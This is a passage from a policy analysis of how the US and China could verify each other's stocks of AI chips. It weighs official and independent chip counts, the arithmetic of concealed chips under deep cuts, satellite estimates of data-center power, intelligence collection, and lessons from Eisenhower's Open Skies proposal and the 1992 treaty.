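The official total appears to cover facilities operating in China, since CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, lists it alongside 13.73 million equipment racks in use and 42 large AI clusters. It should therefore be compared with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million chips inside the country, and it is about 12% lower. Chips that are in storage, broken, or smuggled and unreported could easily account for the gap. ChinaTalk doesn't appear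 to have used the official total, which a reader raised afterwards, so this comparison is a better check on ChinaTalk's figure than the demand estimate is.

The official figures for other dates fit less well. The industry ministry reported 90,000 petaflops at the end of 2024, according to a Fujian government page (2025), and 788,000 six months later, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). If the first figure were for 16-bit arithmetic, it would equal only 91,000 H100-equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk says Chinese buyers got 116,000 H800s, which have nearly the same computing speed as H100s, in 2022 and 2023 alone. The ministry must have changed its counting rule, perhaps from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

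The series looks consistent from June 2025. Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives 2.185 million petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2026, up 177% in a year, which matches a starting point of 788,000. But the rise in the second half of 2025 was about 810,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's output and ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate for all of 2025 combined. Data centers may have been switching on chips bought earlier, the ministry may have started counting more facilities, or outsiders may be missing some supply.

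Beijing itself may not have a direct count. The government's monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaflops of computing power in December 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). If that figure, like the official total, is for 16-bit arithmetic, it is a little over half of that total, and the rest presumably comes from forms that operators or local governments fill in. A Chinese declaration could be wrong by several percent without anyone in Beijing intending to cheat.

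### Whether counting to within 5% would be enough

Intelligence agencies might do better than all of these published estimates. One could argue that either side could easily count the other's chips to within 5%, and that this is accurate enough for a simple agreement. Countries probably won't start seriously hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist for most of the stock. Once negotiations began, each government would also want to prove its own total.

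A 5% error looks optimistic to me as a starting assumption for China's side, and it isn't safe for America's either, given how far off the first estimate of Amazon's chips was. Bloomberg's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by about 50%. The one government estimate on the public record, Kessler's, was too low by a factor of four if it referred to finished chips. Perhaps the classified estimate was better, but it isn't obvious that agencies will beat independent researchers in the next few years. Even without a treaty to evade, export controls have already led Huawei and chip smugglers to hide what they buy. Each country could also reasonably distrust records that the other's chipmakers wrote, and negotiators might have to settle the numbers in a hurry.

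Even 5% can be too much, depending on how deep the cuts are. Suppose a country hides a share of its chips and then destroys an agreed share of the ones it declared. What it has left is:

remaining share = (1 − cut) × (1 − hidden) + hidden

With a 90% cut and 5% hidden, this is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 14.5%. The agreement meant to leave 10%, so the cheating country has 45% more than it should. The formula simplifies to (1 − cut) + cut × hidden, which means the excess is never more than the hidden share itself. It just gets larger compared with what is supposed to be left:

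| Agreed cut | Should remain | Remains if 5% is hidden | Excess over the agreed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% |

If the number of chips left after a cut is to exceed the agreed number by less than 10%, inspectors can miss at most 10% of all chips for a 50% cut, 1.1% for a 90% cut and 0.1% for a 99% cut. No public method in use today comes close to counting either country's chips accurately enough for a 90% or 99% cut.

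An error in the other direction would hurt an honest country. If inspectors overestimated its chip stock by 5% and made it destroy 90% of their estimate, it would be left with 5.5% of its real stock instead of 10%. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing the number of chips each side keeps rather than the number it destroys, though that wouldn't solve the problem of hidden chips.

### Which error matters depends on the limit

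Epoch AI's 2026 estimates are 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei, a ratio of about 26 to 1. A 4% error in the Nvidia estimate would be larger than Huawei's entire estimated output, but the ratio would stay between about 25 and 27 to 1. If Huawei's true output were double the estimate, the ratio would fall to 13 to 1.

For a limit on the two countries' combined output, the absolute error matters, and most of it comes from estimates of US production. A 15% error in an estimate of Nvidia's output, the size of Epoch AI's error on Blackwell, would be about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. A factor-of-two error for Huawei would add at most 880,000.

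A limit that fixed the ratio between the two countries would reverse this. If China could make one H100-equivalent for every 26 American ones, and Huawei were secretly making twice its declared amount, China would be 100% over its quota, but the world total would rise by less than 4%. Washington would need an accurate count of Huawei's chips, and the public estimates aren't nearly accurate enough. The choice of unit would matter about as much as the count. IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the US would have 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if Blackwell chips are rated on 8-bit arithmetic, but 49 times as much if rated on 4-bit.

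Equal production caps would be hardest on the US, whose output is easier to see. Suppose each country could make 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and treat Nvidia and Huawei as the whole of each side. Huawei would already be under the cap. Nvidia would have to cut its output by almost 96%, and 5% of its current production is 1.15 million H100-equivalents, so hiding that much would exceed the entire cap. To be sure the US was within 10% of the cap, China would need to account for Nvidia's current output to within about 0.4%. For the US, missing the same number of chips would mean an error of 11% of Huawei's output. China's view of American production is better than the US view of Chinese production, but it would fall well short of what such a deal required.

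Finally, an agreement might aim to stop any secret project above a certain size, in which case only the absolute number of hidden chips matters. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, and 5% of that is about 90,000. Running all year at 80% use, those 90,000 would supply about 630 million H100-hours, roughly twice the 298 million that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese AI training uses in a year. Both estimates are rough, and many of the hidden chips might be older or badly suited to training. Still, a 5% error that would be tolerable in a ratio could hide a serious training program, and a 5% error in the American stock would hide a much bigger one.

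## Intelligence on chip plants and data centers

Governments keep their intelligence on chips secret, but companies now sell satellite images of a kind that only spy agencies used to have, so outsiders can judge how much such images show. The images give useful estimates for large data centers but show little about a chip plant's output.

### What a satellite sees at a chip plant

A series of images shows when builders clear the land, when the roof goes on, and when cooling equipment, gas tanks and a substation arrive. From the building's outline and number of floors, an analyst can estimate the area of the clean room, the dust-free space where the machines stand. That area limits how many machines the plant could hold, and the substation limits its power use.

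Neither limit gives the number of wafer starts per month. The roof hides the machines, so the clean room could be full or still lack its lithography tools. Power use is a weak guide to output because the plant cools and filters its air around the clock, however busy it is. Truck traffic is also a weak guide because wafers take up so little space. A standard box holds 25 wafers and takes up about 0.05 cubic metres, so the 20,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis allotted to Ascend dies would fill 800 boxes, or about one large truck. Imagery also can't show whether those wafers hold phone processors or AI dies, or how many of the dies work.

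Analysts of nuclear weapons have the same problem. Newsmax's *Satellite Images Show Upgrades at China's Nuclear Sites* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report on new construction at Chinese plants that probably make warhead parts. Hui Zhang, a Harvard physicist, said in that report that the images show the plants expanding but not how many warheads they have produced. Zhang added that some of the changes could be safety upgrades.

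Estimates of wafer capacity therefore depend heavily on human sources. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites unnamed sources who put China's output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to reach 45,000 by the end of 2025. The two may define "advanced" differently, but photographs of a plant's roof could not show which figure is closer to actual output.

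### The plants at Guanlan

In May 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei was behind three new chip plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Its reporters used satellite images, visits near the sites and several people familiar with the matter, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*. The images came from the American company Planet Labs, as heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* notes. The newspaper compared pictures from 2022 and April 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*.

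The images supported claims that the plants had gone up quickly since 2022 and shared a distinctive style, which hints at a common builder. They could not show who controlled the plants or what they were for. Huawei reportedly ran one plant itself, while the other two belonged to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of a Huawei laboratory, and SwaySure, a state-owned memory company.

Even that division is disputed. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, cites sources who say the plant identified as Huawei's was probably one of SwaySure's. It also mentions a satellite analysis by the Korean outlet The Elec that suggests SwaySure runs three plants.

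A mistake of this kind would greatly affect an estimate of AI chip production. If memory is what limits Huawei's output, another logic plant would add few finished chips, while a memory plant that began making HBM could add many.

It is still unclear who controls some Chinese chip plants. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a reported partnership between Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government to build a memory plant in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) says the plant is part of an alleged network of at least 11 that Huawei runs behind state-owned companies. Huawei denies that the network exists. To list every plant Huawei controls, inspectors would need ownership records or informants as well as images.

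### Turning cooling equipment into a number of chips

Data centers are easier to assess because AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from the equipment to the number of chips. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Then they use two formulas:

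IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. The overhead in the second formula covers everything in the racks besides the AI chips, such as ordinary processors and network switches. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 800 watts would need about 1,400 watts.

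*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The paper excludes the north zone because it had too few cooling towers for dense racks of AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

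Cottier and Bye then tried to work out which buildings were running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. They found these ghosts on several cooling towers, and what looked like water vapour above at least one. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts those three buildings at 170 megawatts, assuming a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. The occupancy figure covers the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's own racks could be fuller or emptier. Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which implies 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including overheads. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

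| Assumption | IT power in use | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 170 MW | 113,000 |
| Actual power lower by a factor of 1.4 | 121 MW | 81,000 |
| Actual power higher by a factor of 1.4 | 238 MW | 158,000 |
| Every rack full | 224 MW | 149,000 |
| 1.37 kW per chip instead of 1.5 | 170 MW | 124,000 |

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 1.37 kilowatts comes from its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page, which covers another Inner Mongolian site that Epoch AI thinks is full of 910Cs. Dividing that site's 221 megawatts by the number of 910Cs needed for its estimated computing power gives a slightly lower wattage per chip than at Horinger.

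Together, these errors produce a wide range. Cottier and Bye's central estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If every chip were a 910C, which they rate at 0.76 of an H100, that interval would be 47,000 to 186,000 chips.

The power estimate is better supported than the chip count. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI checked its cooling-based estimate of 286 megawatts against the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). At a Google site in Nebraska, the cooling model gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But Epoch AI once got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It has since tuned the model on sites with known values, so the model's good fit to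 those sites may overstate its accuracy.

Imagery also doesn't show which chips are inside. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Huawei's, according to SemiAnalysis, as cited by Xataka. If the 170 megawatts at Horinger powered smuggled chips of that kind, the site would hold roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei presumably fills its own data centers with its own chips, but it is less safe to assume that other Chinese owners use Huawei chips. Epoch AI can say only that the chips at the VNET site "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

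### Checking production against deployed chips

A reliable count of Ascend chips installed in data centers gives a lower bound on production, which is useful because the memory calculations mostly give upper bounds. The VNET site's estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents would be about 162,000 910Cs, at 0.76 H100-equivalents each. Adding Horinger's 105,000 chips brings the total for the two sites to about 267,000.

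That is more than the Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000 Ascends for 2025. Both figures could be right, because the two sites may include chips made in 2024 and early 2026. But Cottier and Bye think a third site, Huawei's campus at Wuhu, is as large as Horinger, and Huawei has many other customers. If these estimates are even roughly right, 200,000 is hard to believe as a count of finished chips.

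Satellite images could also test Epoch AI's figures. Its sales data put Huawei's sales of the 910C at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, but its memory model puts production at only 610,000 by the end of 2025, with 430,000 more in all of 2026. For both to be right, Huawei would have had to deliver about 300,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 450 megawatts, more than two and a half times what Horinger uses. Epoch AI assumes a four-month lag between sale and use, so this extra capacity should have started up by about August. If a thorough search of Chinese sites couldn't find it, either the two figures use inconsistent data or many chips are in storage.

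Horinger is not a fully independent check. Cottier and Bye estimated its megawatts from imagery, but they used Huawei's estimated sales to decide which chips were in each building. Limited coverage is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes about 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30–78%, and most of the sites in it are American. Epoch AI also warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

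A data center can also have room for more chips than it holds. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* points out that China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt of IT power would run about 665,000 Ascends, or four-fifths of what Huawei shipped in 2025. Anyone who assumed these buildings were full would overestimate China's chip production.

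### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how a state could check that its rival has no secret data centers or scattered collections of chips. One of the six "layers" of verification they propose is national intelligence, which includes human, cyber and signals intelligence. Its main advantages are that states already do it and may not need the other side's consent. But they call its effectiveness "unclear" and say it is more adversarial than the alternatives and harder for third parties to verify. They treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers.

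The working paper based these judgements on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. Because the research is unclassified, the paper left intelligence out of its list of technical problems to solve. It is therefore a reasonable guide to where intelligence could help, but not to how often it would find a hidden site.

Hiding 5% of China's estimated domestic stock would mean concealing about 118,000 910Cs. At a single site, these chips would use nearly 180 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* observes that cooling equipment at large sites is hard to hide. If the chips were spread over 20 sites, each site would use about 9 megawatts, which an existing factory or ordinary data center could easily conceal. Some large sites are also hard to assess from outside. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, can hold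 tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external cooling fans.

Baker and colleagues argue that splitting the chips across an extremely decentralized network would probably require many accomplices, any of whom might talk. That makes human sources more useful in the cases where satellites help least.

### What spies and hackers have obtained

In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The operation, called Shotgiant, collected emails, internal documents and source code. The NSA wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese military and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries. Huawei wasn't making AI chips then, and it has had more than a decade to improve its security. But someone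 with similar access today could probably read its production schedules instead of having to estimate its output.

The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. In 2023 the CIA's director said the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network, and in 2025 it posted recruitment videos in Mandarin. The CIA might now have a source at SMIC, but there is no public evidence of one.

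China's known intelligence successes have come from both hacking and insiders. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, whose department runs the chip export controls. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported in 2020 that a group probably based in China had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies and stolen designs and source code. In 2025, the security company Proofpoint described Chinese phishing campaigns against Taiwanese chipmakers and investment analysts who follow them, a sensible target for anyone who wants to know how many chips a company is making.

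Insiders can also reveal information about chips and plants. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and computing systems to benefit Chinese companies and the Chinese government. In 2023, South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing plant blueprints. Prosecutors say he wanted to build a copy of the plant in Xi'an, but blueprints could also reveal a plant's capacity.

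Most of these cases involve designs or policy, and none has publicly produced a count of AI chips. They show that each side can get inside the other's organisations, but stealing a chip's design doesn't reveal how many of the chips a factory has made.

### Does an open society give China the better view?

A common argument is that China finds it easier to get people and information out of American and allied facilities because those societies are open, while the United States leads in satellites, intercepts and other technical collection. If so, the two advantages might partly cancel out.

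There is good evidence that American data centers are easier to observe from abroad than Chinese ones. American local governments publish construction and air-quality permits online, where an analyst in Beijing can download them. These permits can list the number and power of a site's backup generators and sometimes include blueprints. The largest American sites are also conspicuous. Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data, and a major Chinese data provider restricted some foreign customers' access to corporate records.

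But some information is available in China, even about Horinger. Epoch AI learned from a local government announcement that one building there had passed its completion filing, and found the occupancy rate and the planned capacity of a future building in published reports. Journalists got close to the Guanlan plants and found people willing to talk. US information is also incomplete. Google doesn't publish how many of its own chips it has, and public permits don't include the number of chips in a building. Most American-designed chips also come from Taiwan, where a 2022 law made it a crime to steal key technologies for a foreign power.

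The second half is harder to test because the best American systems are secret. The Snowden documents show that US collection was very capable, but they are old. China has been catching up in space, and the US Space Force says it has more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance. Chinese investors can buy similar images. CFi.CN's *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速* (2026) summarises a research note that used China's commercial Jilin-1 satellites to follow Micron's and TSMC's construction in the United States. The images largely matched what the companies had already announced.

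The claim seems about half right. China gains from American openness, especially for large data centers. An American lead in technical collection is plausible, but the main gap in Washington's knowledge is wafer starts and yield, which aren't visible from orbit. Intercepts and hacking could reveal them, though China is clearly good at hacking too. Outsiders can't tell whether the two countries' advantages cancel out. ChinaTalk could only hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power.

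### The 1972 rule and its limits for chips

Arms control treaties have protected some kinds of intelligence collection since 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both agreements let each side check compliance with its "national technical means", a term the texts left undefined but which chiefly meant satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means, for example by blinding a satellite, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. Later nuclear treaties repeated these promises.

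Two qualifications would matter a great deal for chips. First, the treaties protected only intelligence collection that was consistent with international law, which included satellites but not flights through the other side's airspace, such as the American U-2 missions of the 1950s. Hacking into a chipmaker's servers would probably not qualify either. Second, neither side had to change its existing construction or assembly practices. Missile silos and large radars stood in the open, so a ban on new concealment kept them visible. Chip plants have always had roofs, so a rule copied from 1972 would allow production inside them to stay hidden from satellites.

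Extending the rule to cyber intelligence would create another problem, because the United States and China would be very unlikely to promise to leave their chipmakers' networks open to each other. Baker and colleagues note that stronger AI security, which both countries want for other reasons, could make cyber intelligence less useful for verification.

No such rule binds the two countries today. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002, New START expired on 5 February 2026, and China was never a party to either. The closest equivalent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also forbids interference with national technical means. Both countries have signed it, but neither has ratified it, and it isn't in force.

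### Why secret findings are hard to use in a shared count

Suppose China declared 800,000 Ascend chips and the CIA had a stolen spreadsheet listing a million. To prove its case, Washington would have to show evidence that might expose the person or the intrusion it came from. If Washington withheld the evidence, Beijing could say the claim was made up, and other countries would have no way to judge who was right.

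Something similar happened in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a US arms control official, accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Newsmax reports that the monitoring chief of the test-ban organisation said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China called the accusation "completely groundless". The US may have had better evidence, but others couldn't check the accusation, so it didn't settle the dispute.

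Satellite images are easier to share. In 1993, after seeing American images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency backed a demand to inspect the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The images gave the agency grounds to request access, but they couldn't show how much plutonium North Korea had made. An image of an undeclared data center could also support a request for access. To agree on the number of chips inside, the two governments would also need a shared method for interpreting the images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that even Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse them.

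A government that challenges a declaration also reveals how accurately it can count the other side's chips. If China had 1 million chips, and Washington rejected a declaration of 800,000 but accepted one of 900,000, Beijing would learn that it could probably hide 100,000. A government might therefore choose not to challenge small discrepancies, even when its secret estimate was right. An estimate accurate to within 5%, which some people expect intelligence agencies to achieve, would reassure only the government that held it.

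## Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and unequal openness

Two governments can avoid some arguments over secret evidence by letting each other collect evidence openly. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed this to the Soviet Union at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. Soviet leaders turned him down, probably in part because the same access would have been worth far more to Washington than to Moscow.

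### What Eisenhower offered

Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and let the other take as many aerial photographs of its territory as it liked. The plan, soon known as Open Skies, put no limit on weapons. Eisenhower wanted to reduce the danger of surprise attack first, and hoped that disarmament would then be easier to inspect.

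In the same speech, Eisenhower said his government knew of no method that could make certain a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, and no accounting method that could establish its true spending on arms. Aerial photographs could show bombers on a runway but not the number of bombs in a bunker.

*Open Skies* (Boulden 1990) describes the plan that American negotiators submitted in August 1955 for carrying out the proposal. The two countries would exchange lists of forces, bases and military plants in stages, with each receiving the same kind of information at the same time. Observers could make spot checks immediately. Each country would fly its own aircraft, with a representative of the host country on board.

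The French prime minister, Edgar Faure, proposed something closer to mutual accounting at Geneva. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference to the Department of State*, he wanted states to publish their force levels and military programs, in money and in physical terms, and he wanted inspectors to check the figures. Faure thought this could begin before anyone agreed on reductions.

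### What Washington expected to gain

The American plan came out of a meeting of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, then an assistant to Eisenhower, organised at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. Max Millikan of MIT suggested mutual aerial inspection, an idea he had heard at an arms control session in Cambridge. The panel believed that the US led in most areas of military capability but might lose its lead within five years. It therefore wanted a proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow refused, Washington could justify a large arms program to keep its lead.

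John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, hesitated over the offer until shortly before the speech. In a top secret cable of 20 July, *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, he reported that military advisers agreed "we would gain more information than would Soviets". He also hoped the offer would weaken the Soviet slogan "ban the bomb". The offer was meant to look spontaneous, so he asked that nobody in Washington hint at any planning. That evening Eisenhower discussed it at length with his advisers. A diplomat who was present, whose account appears in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*, recalled a debate about how to fit the offer into the speech but no argument against it.

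American intelligence officials, too, saw that inspections could be used to collect intelligence. Their planning papers are in a file that the CIA released under the unrelated title *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955). The first purpose of inspection was to warn of a surprise attack, but the officials also expected it to expand into coverage of "essential information on Soviet developments and capabilities". Of the eight groups planning the inspections, one dealt with steel, one with industry and power, and one with budgets and finance. Eisenhower may well have been sincere about preventing surprise attack, but Soviet officials had some reason to suspect an intelligence operation.

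### Why Moscow refused

Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Nikolai Bulganin, who chaired the Soviet delegation, had said the proposal seemed to have real merit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that he disagreed. He called the plan "nothing more than a bald espionage plot".

That remark reflects a difference in how much each side already knew about the other. A Soviet analyst in 1955 could buy detailed American maps and read what generals told Congress about their budgets. American planners relied on captured German wartime photographs and the memories of returning prisoners and defectors for information about much of the Soviet interior. An equal number of flights would therefore have added much more to American knowledge than to Soviet knowledge.

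The photographs could also have helped American bomber crews find their targets. Soviet negotiators objected in 1957 that American commanders wanted to learn where the Soviet Union's most important industrial and communications centers were. The US had more bombers that could reach the other side's territory, so better maps of targets would have helped it more.

Secrecy may also have served to hide the Soviet Union's weakness. Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer, writes in a magazine memoir that his father feared the West might be tempted to launch a nuclear strike if it learned how weak the country was (Khrushchev, 2000). Eisenhower had given the Soviet leader a brochure of sample photographs, taken from six miles up, that were clear enough to show a man reading a newspaper in his courtyard. According to Sergei, the brochure convinced his father never to let American planes in.

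This is a son's recollection after 45 years, and no Soviet official would have said it publicly in 1955. But it fits what the US later learned about Soviet bombers and missiles. Sergei acknowledges that secrecy also had a drawback, because the refusal made Western leaders think the Soviet Union was hiding something very dangerous.

Soviet officials raised other objections in public, mainly that the plan included no disarmament. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, was willing to consider aerial photography only at the final stage of an agreement to reduce arms. Bulganin objected that the plan left out American forces and bases in other countries. He also told the Soviet parliament that both countries were large enough to hide anything they wanted. This is in some tension with the charge of espionage, but the two are compatible, since photographs might miss a hidden missile and still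 show where the steelworks were.

### Ground posts and equal zones

Two months before Geneva, the Soviet Union had proposed its own safeguard against surprise attack. Observers at control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields would watch for troops or equipment gathering for an attack. This would have warned both sides of mobilisation without giving either a map of the other's whole territory.

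Washington would accept the posts alongside flights but not in place of them. Its August 1955 plan included the posts, and *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers* (Eisenhower, 1956) contains another offer to combine posts and flights. The American position makes sense if the main fear was a nuclear attack by air. An observer at a known airfield could report unusual activity there but could not find an undeclared airfield.

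In November 1956 the Soviet government moved some way towards the American position by saying it would consider aerial photography up to 800 km on either side of the line between the two blocs in Europe. A NATO paper (1956) called this the only new point of substance in the Soviet declaration. Photographing only this strip would have been a fairer exchange from Moscow's point of view, because the strip contained many of the Western forces Moscow most wanted to watch and left out most of the Soviet Union.

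The two sides spent much of 1957 trying to draw equal zones. Moscow objected that an American proposal for Europe took in too much of the Warsaw Pact and too little of NATO. For the Far East, Moscow suggested a zone with 7,129,000 square kilometres of Soviet territory and 7,063,000 of American. Those areas differ by less than 1%, but what they contained could differ greatly. As Boulden explains, an empty part of the Soviet Union was not a fair exchange for an equal area of the United States with bases and factories in it.

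The US and its allies also offered an Arctic zone. Soviet negotiators replied that flights over barren land would produce no useful information. The US took a similar plan to the UN Security Council in late April 1958. On 2 May, ten of the eleven members voted for it and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

### The U-2 and the two mistaken gaps

By then the US had been photographing Soviet territory for almost two years without permission. The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters and missiles to reach, made its first flight over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. The CIA expected Soviet radar to fail to detect it. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum for Record* (1956), Eisenhower's staff understood that he wanted flights at the maximum rate until the first evidence that the Soviets were tracking them.

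Soviet radar picked up the first flight, and Moscow protested. By October 1956, Eisenhower was telling advisers that he was discouraged and that the flights looked to the world like unjustified violations of sovereignty, according to the Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum for the Record* (1956). In December 1958 he questioned whether to continue, because Soviet radar had tracked the plane on almost every mission west of the Urals, according to the library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958). He still approved more flights. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's plane on the 24th flight, and the overflights ended.

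The U-2 made 24 flights over the Soviet Union in almost four years, about one every two months, but its photographs helped correct a large US overestimate of Soviet bomber strength. In the mid-1950s, US intelligence had forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, with the highest forecasts near 800. Politicians and the Air Force warned of a "bomber gap". A fly-past in Moscow in July 1955 had added to the alarm, reportedly because the same few bombers circled back and passed the crowd twice. Photographs from the first U-2 flights showed several bomber bases with none of the new long-range jets. By 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

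The "missile gap" lasted longer. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans believed it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. Khrushchev encouraged this belief, boasting in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, but he didn't want to reveal the U-2 evidence, and the flights had covered too little of the Soviet Union to rule out launch sites elsewhere. John F. Kennedy was able to campaign on the missile gap in 1960.

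In August 1960, a US Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. As late as June 1961, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By September, more satellite images had lowered the estimate to 10 to 25, which was probably still too high.

Analysts could do this because the early missiles needed large, fixed launch sites. The analysts could not see how many missiles a factory was making, so the images tested Khrushchev's boast only indirectly. If he had had hundreds of missiles ready to fire, there would have been many more launch sites.

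Being seen clearly can do a weaker state considerable harm even if nobody attacks it. In October 1961 the US government said publicly that its nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's. The United States did not then attack, as Sergei Khrushchev says his father had feared it would. But the Soviet leader could no longer bluff about his missiles, and many historians think this helps explain why he sent some to Cuba in 1962.

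Satellites also made Soviet consent much less important. Sputnik had crossed other countries without their permission, which made it hard for Moscow to claim that its sovereignty extended into space. Soviet diplomats objected to spy satellites at the UN until about 1963, when the Soviet Union already had its own. In 1972 the two superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites.

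### How the 1992 treaty handled inequality

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989, and NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Each member had to open its whole territory to unarmed observation flights. It could restrict these flights for flight safety but not for national security. An observing country gave 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then submitted a flight plan.

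Negotiators set quotas to account for differences in countries' size. The US had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus, which counted as one country. Germany had to accept up to 12 and Portugal up to two. No country could make more flights than it had to accept, so the US could not use its greater wealth to fly over Russia more than 42 times a year.

The Open Skies Treaty dealt with differences in technology by limiting the sensors. Cameras could show detail no finer than 30 cm, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck, and radar could show detail no finer than about three metres. Every member had to be able to buy the types of sensor used, and the host could inspect the equipment before the flight. A host that distrusted a visiting aircraft could insist on supplying its own.

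The observing and observed countries each got a set of the images, and any other member could buy a copy. This helped countries without spy satellites, and members could show the images to each other without exposing an intelligence source. In December 2018, for example, the US and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels.

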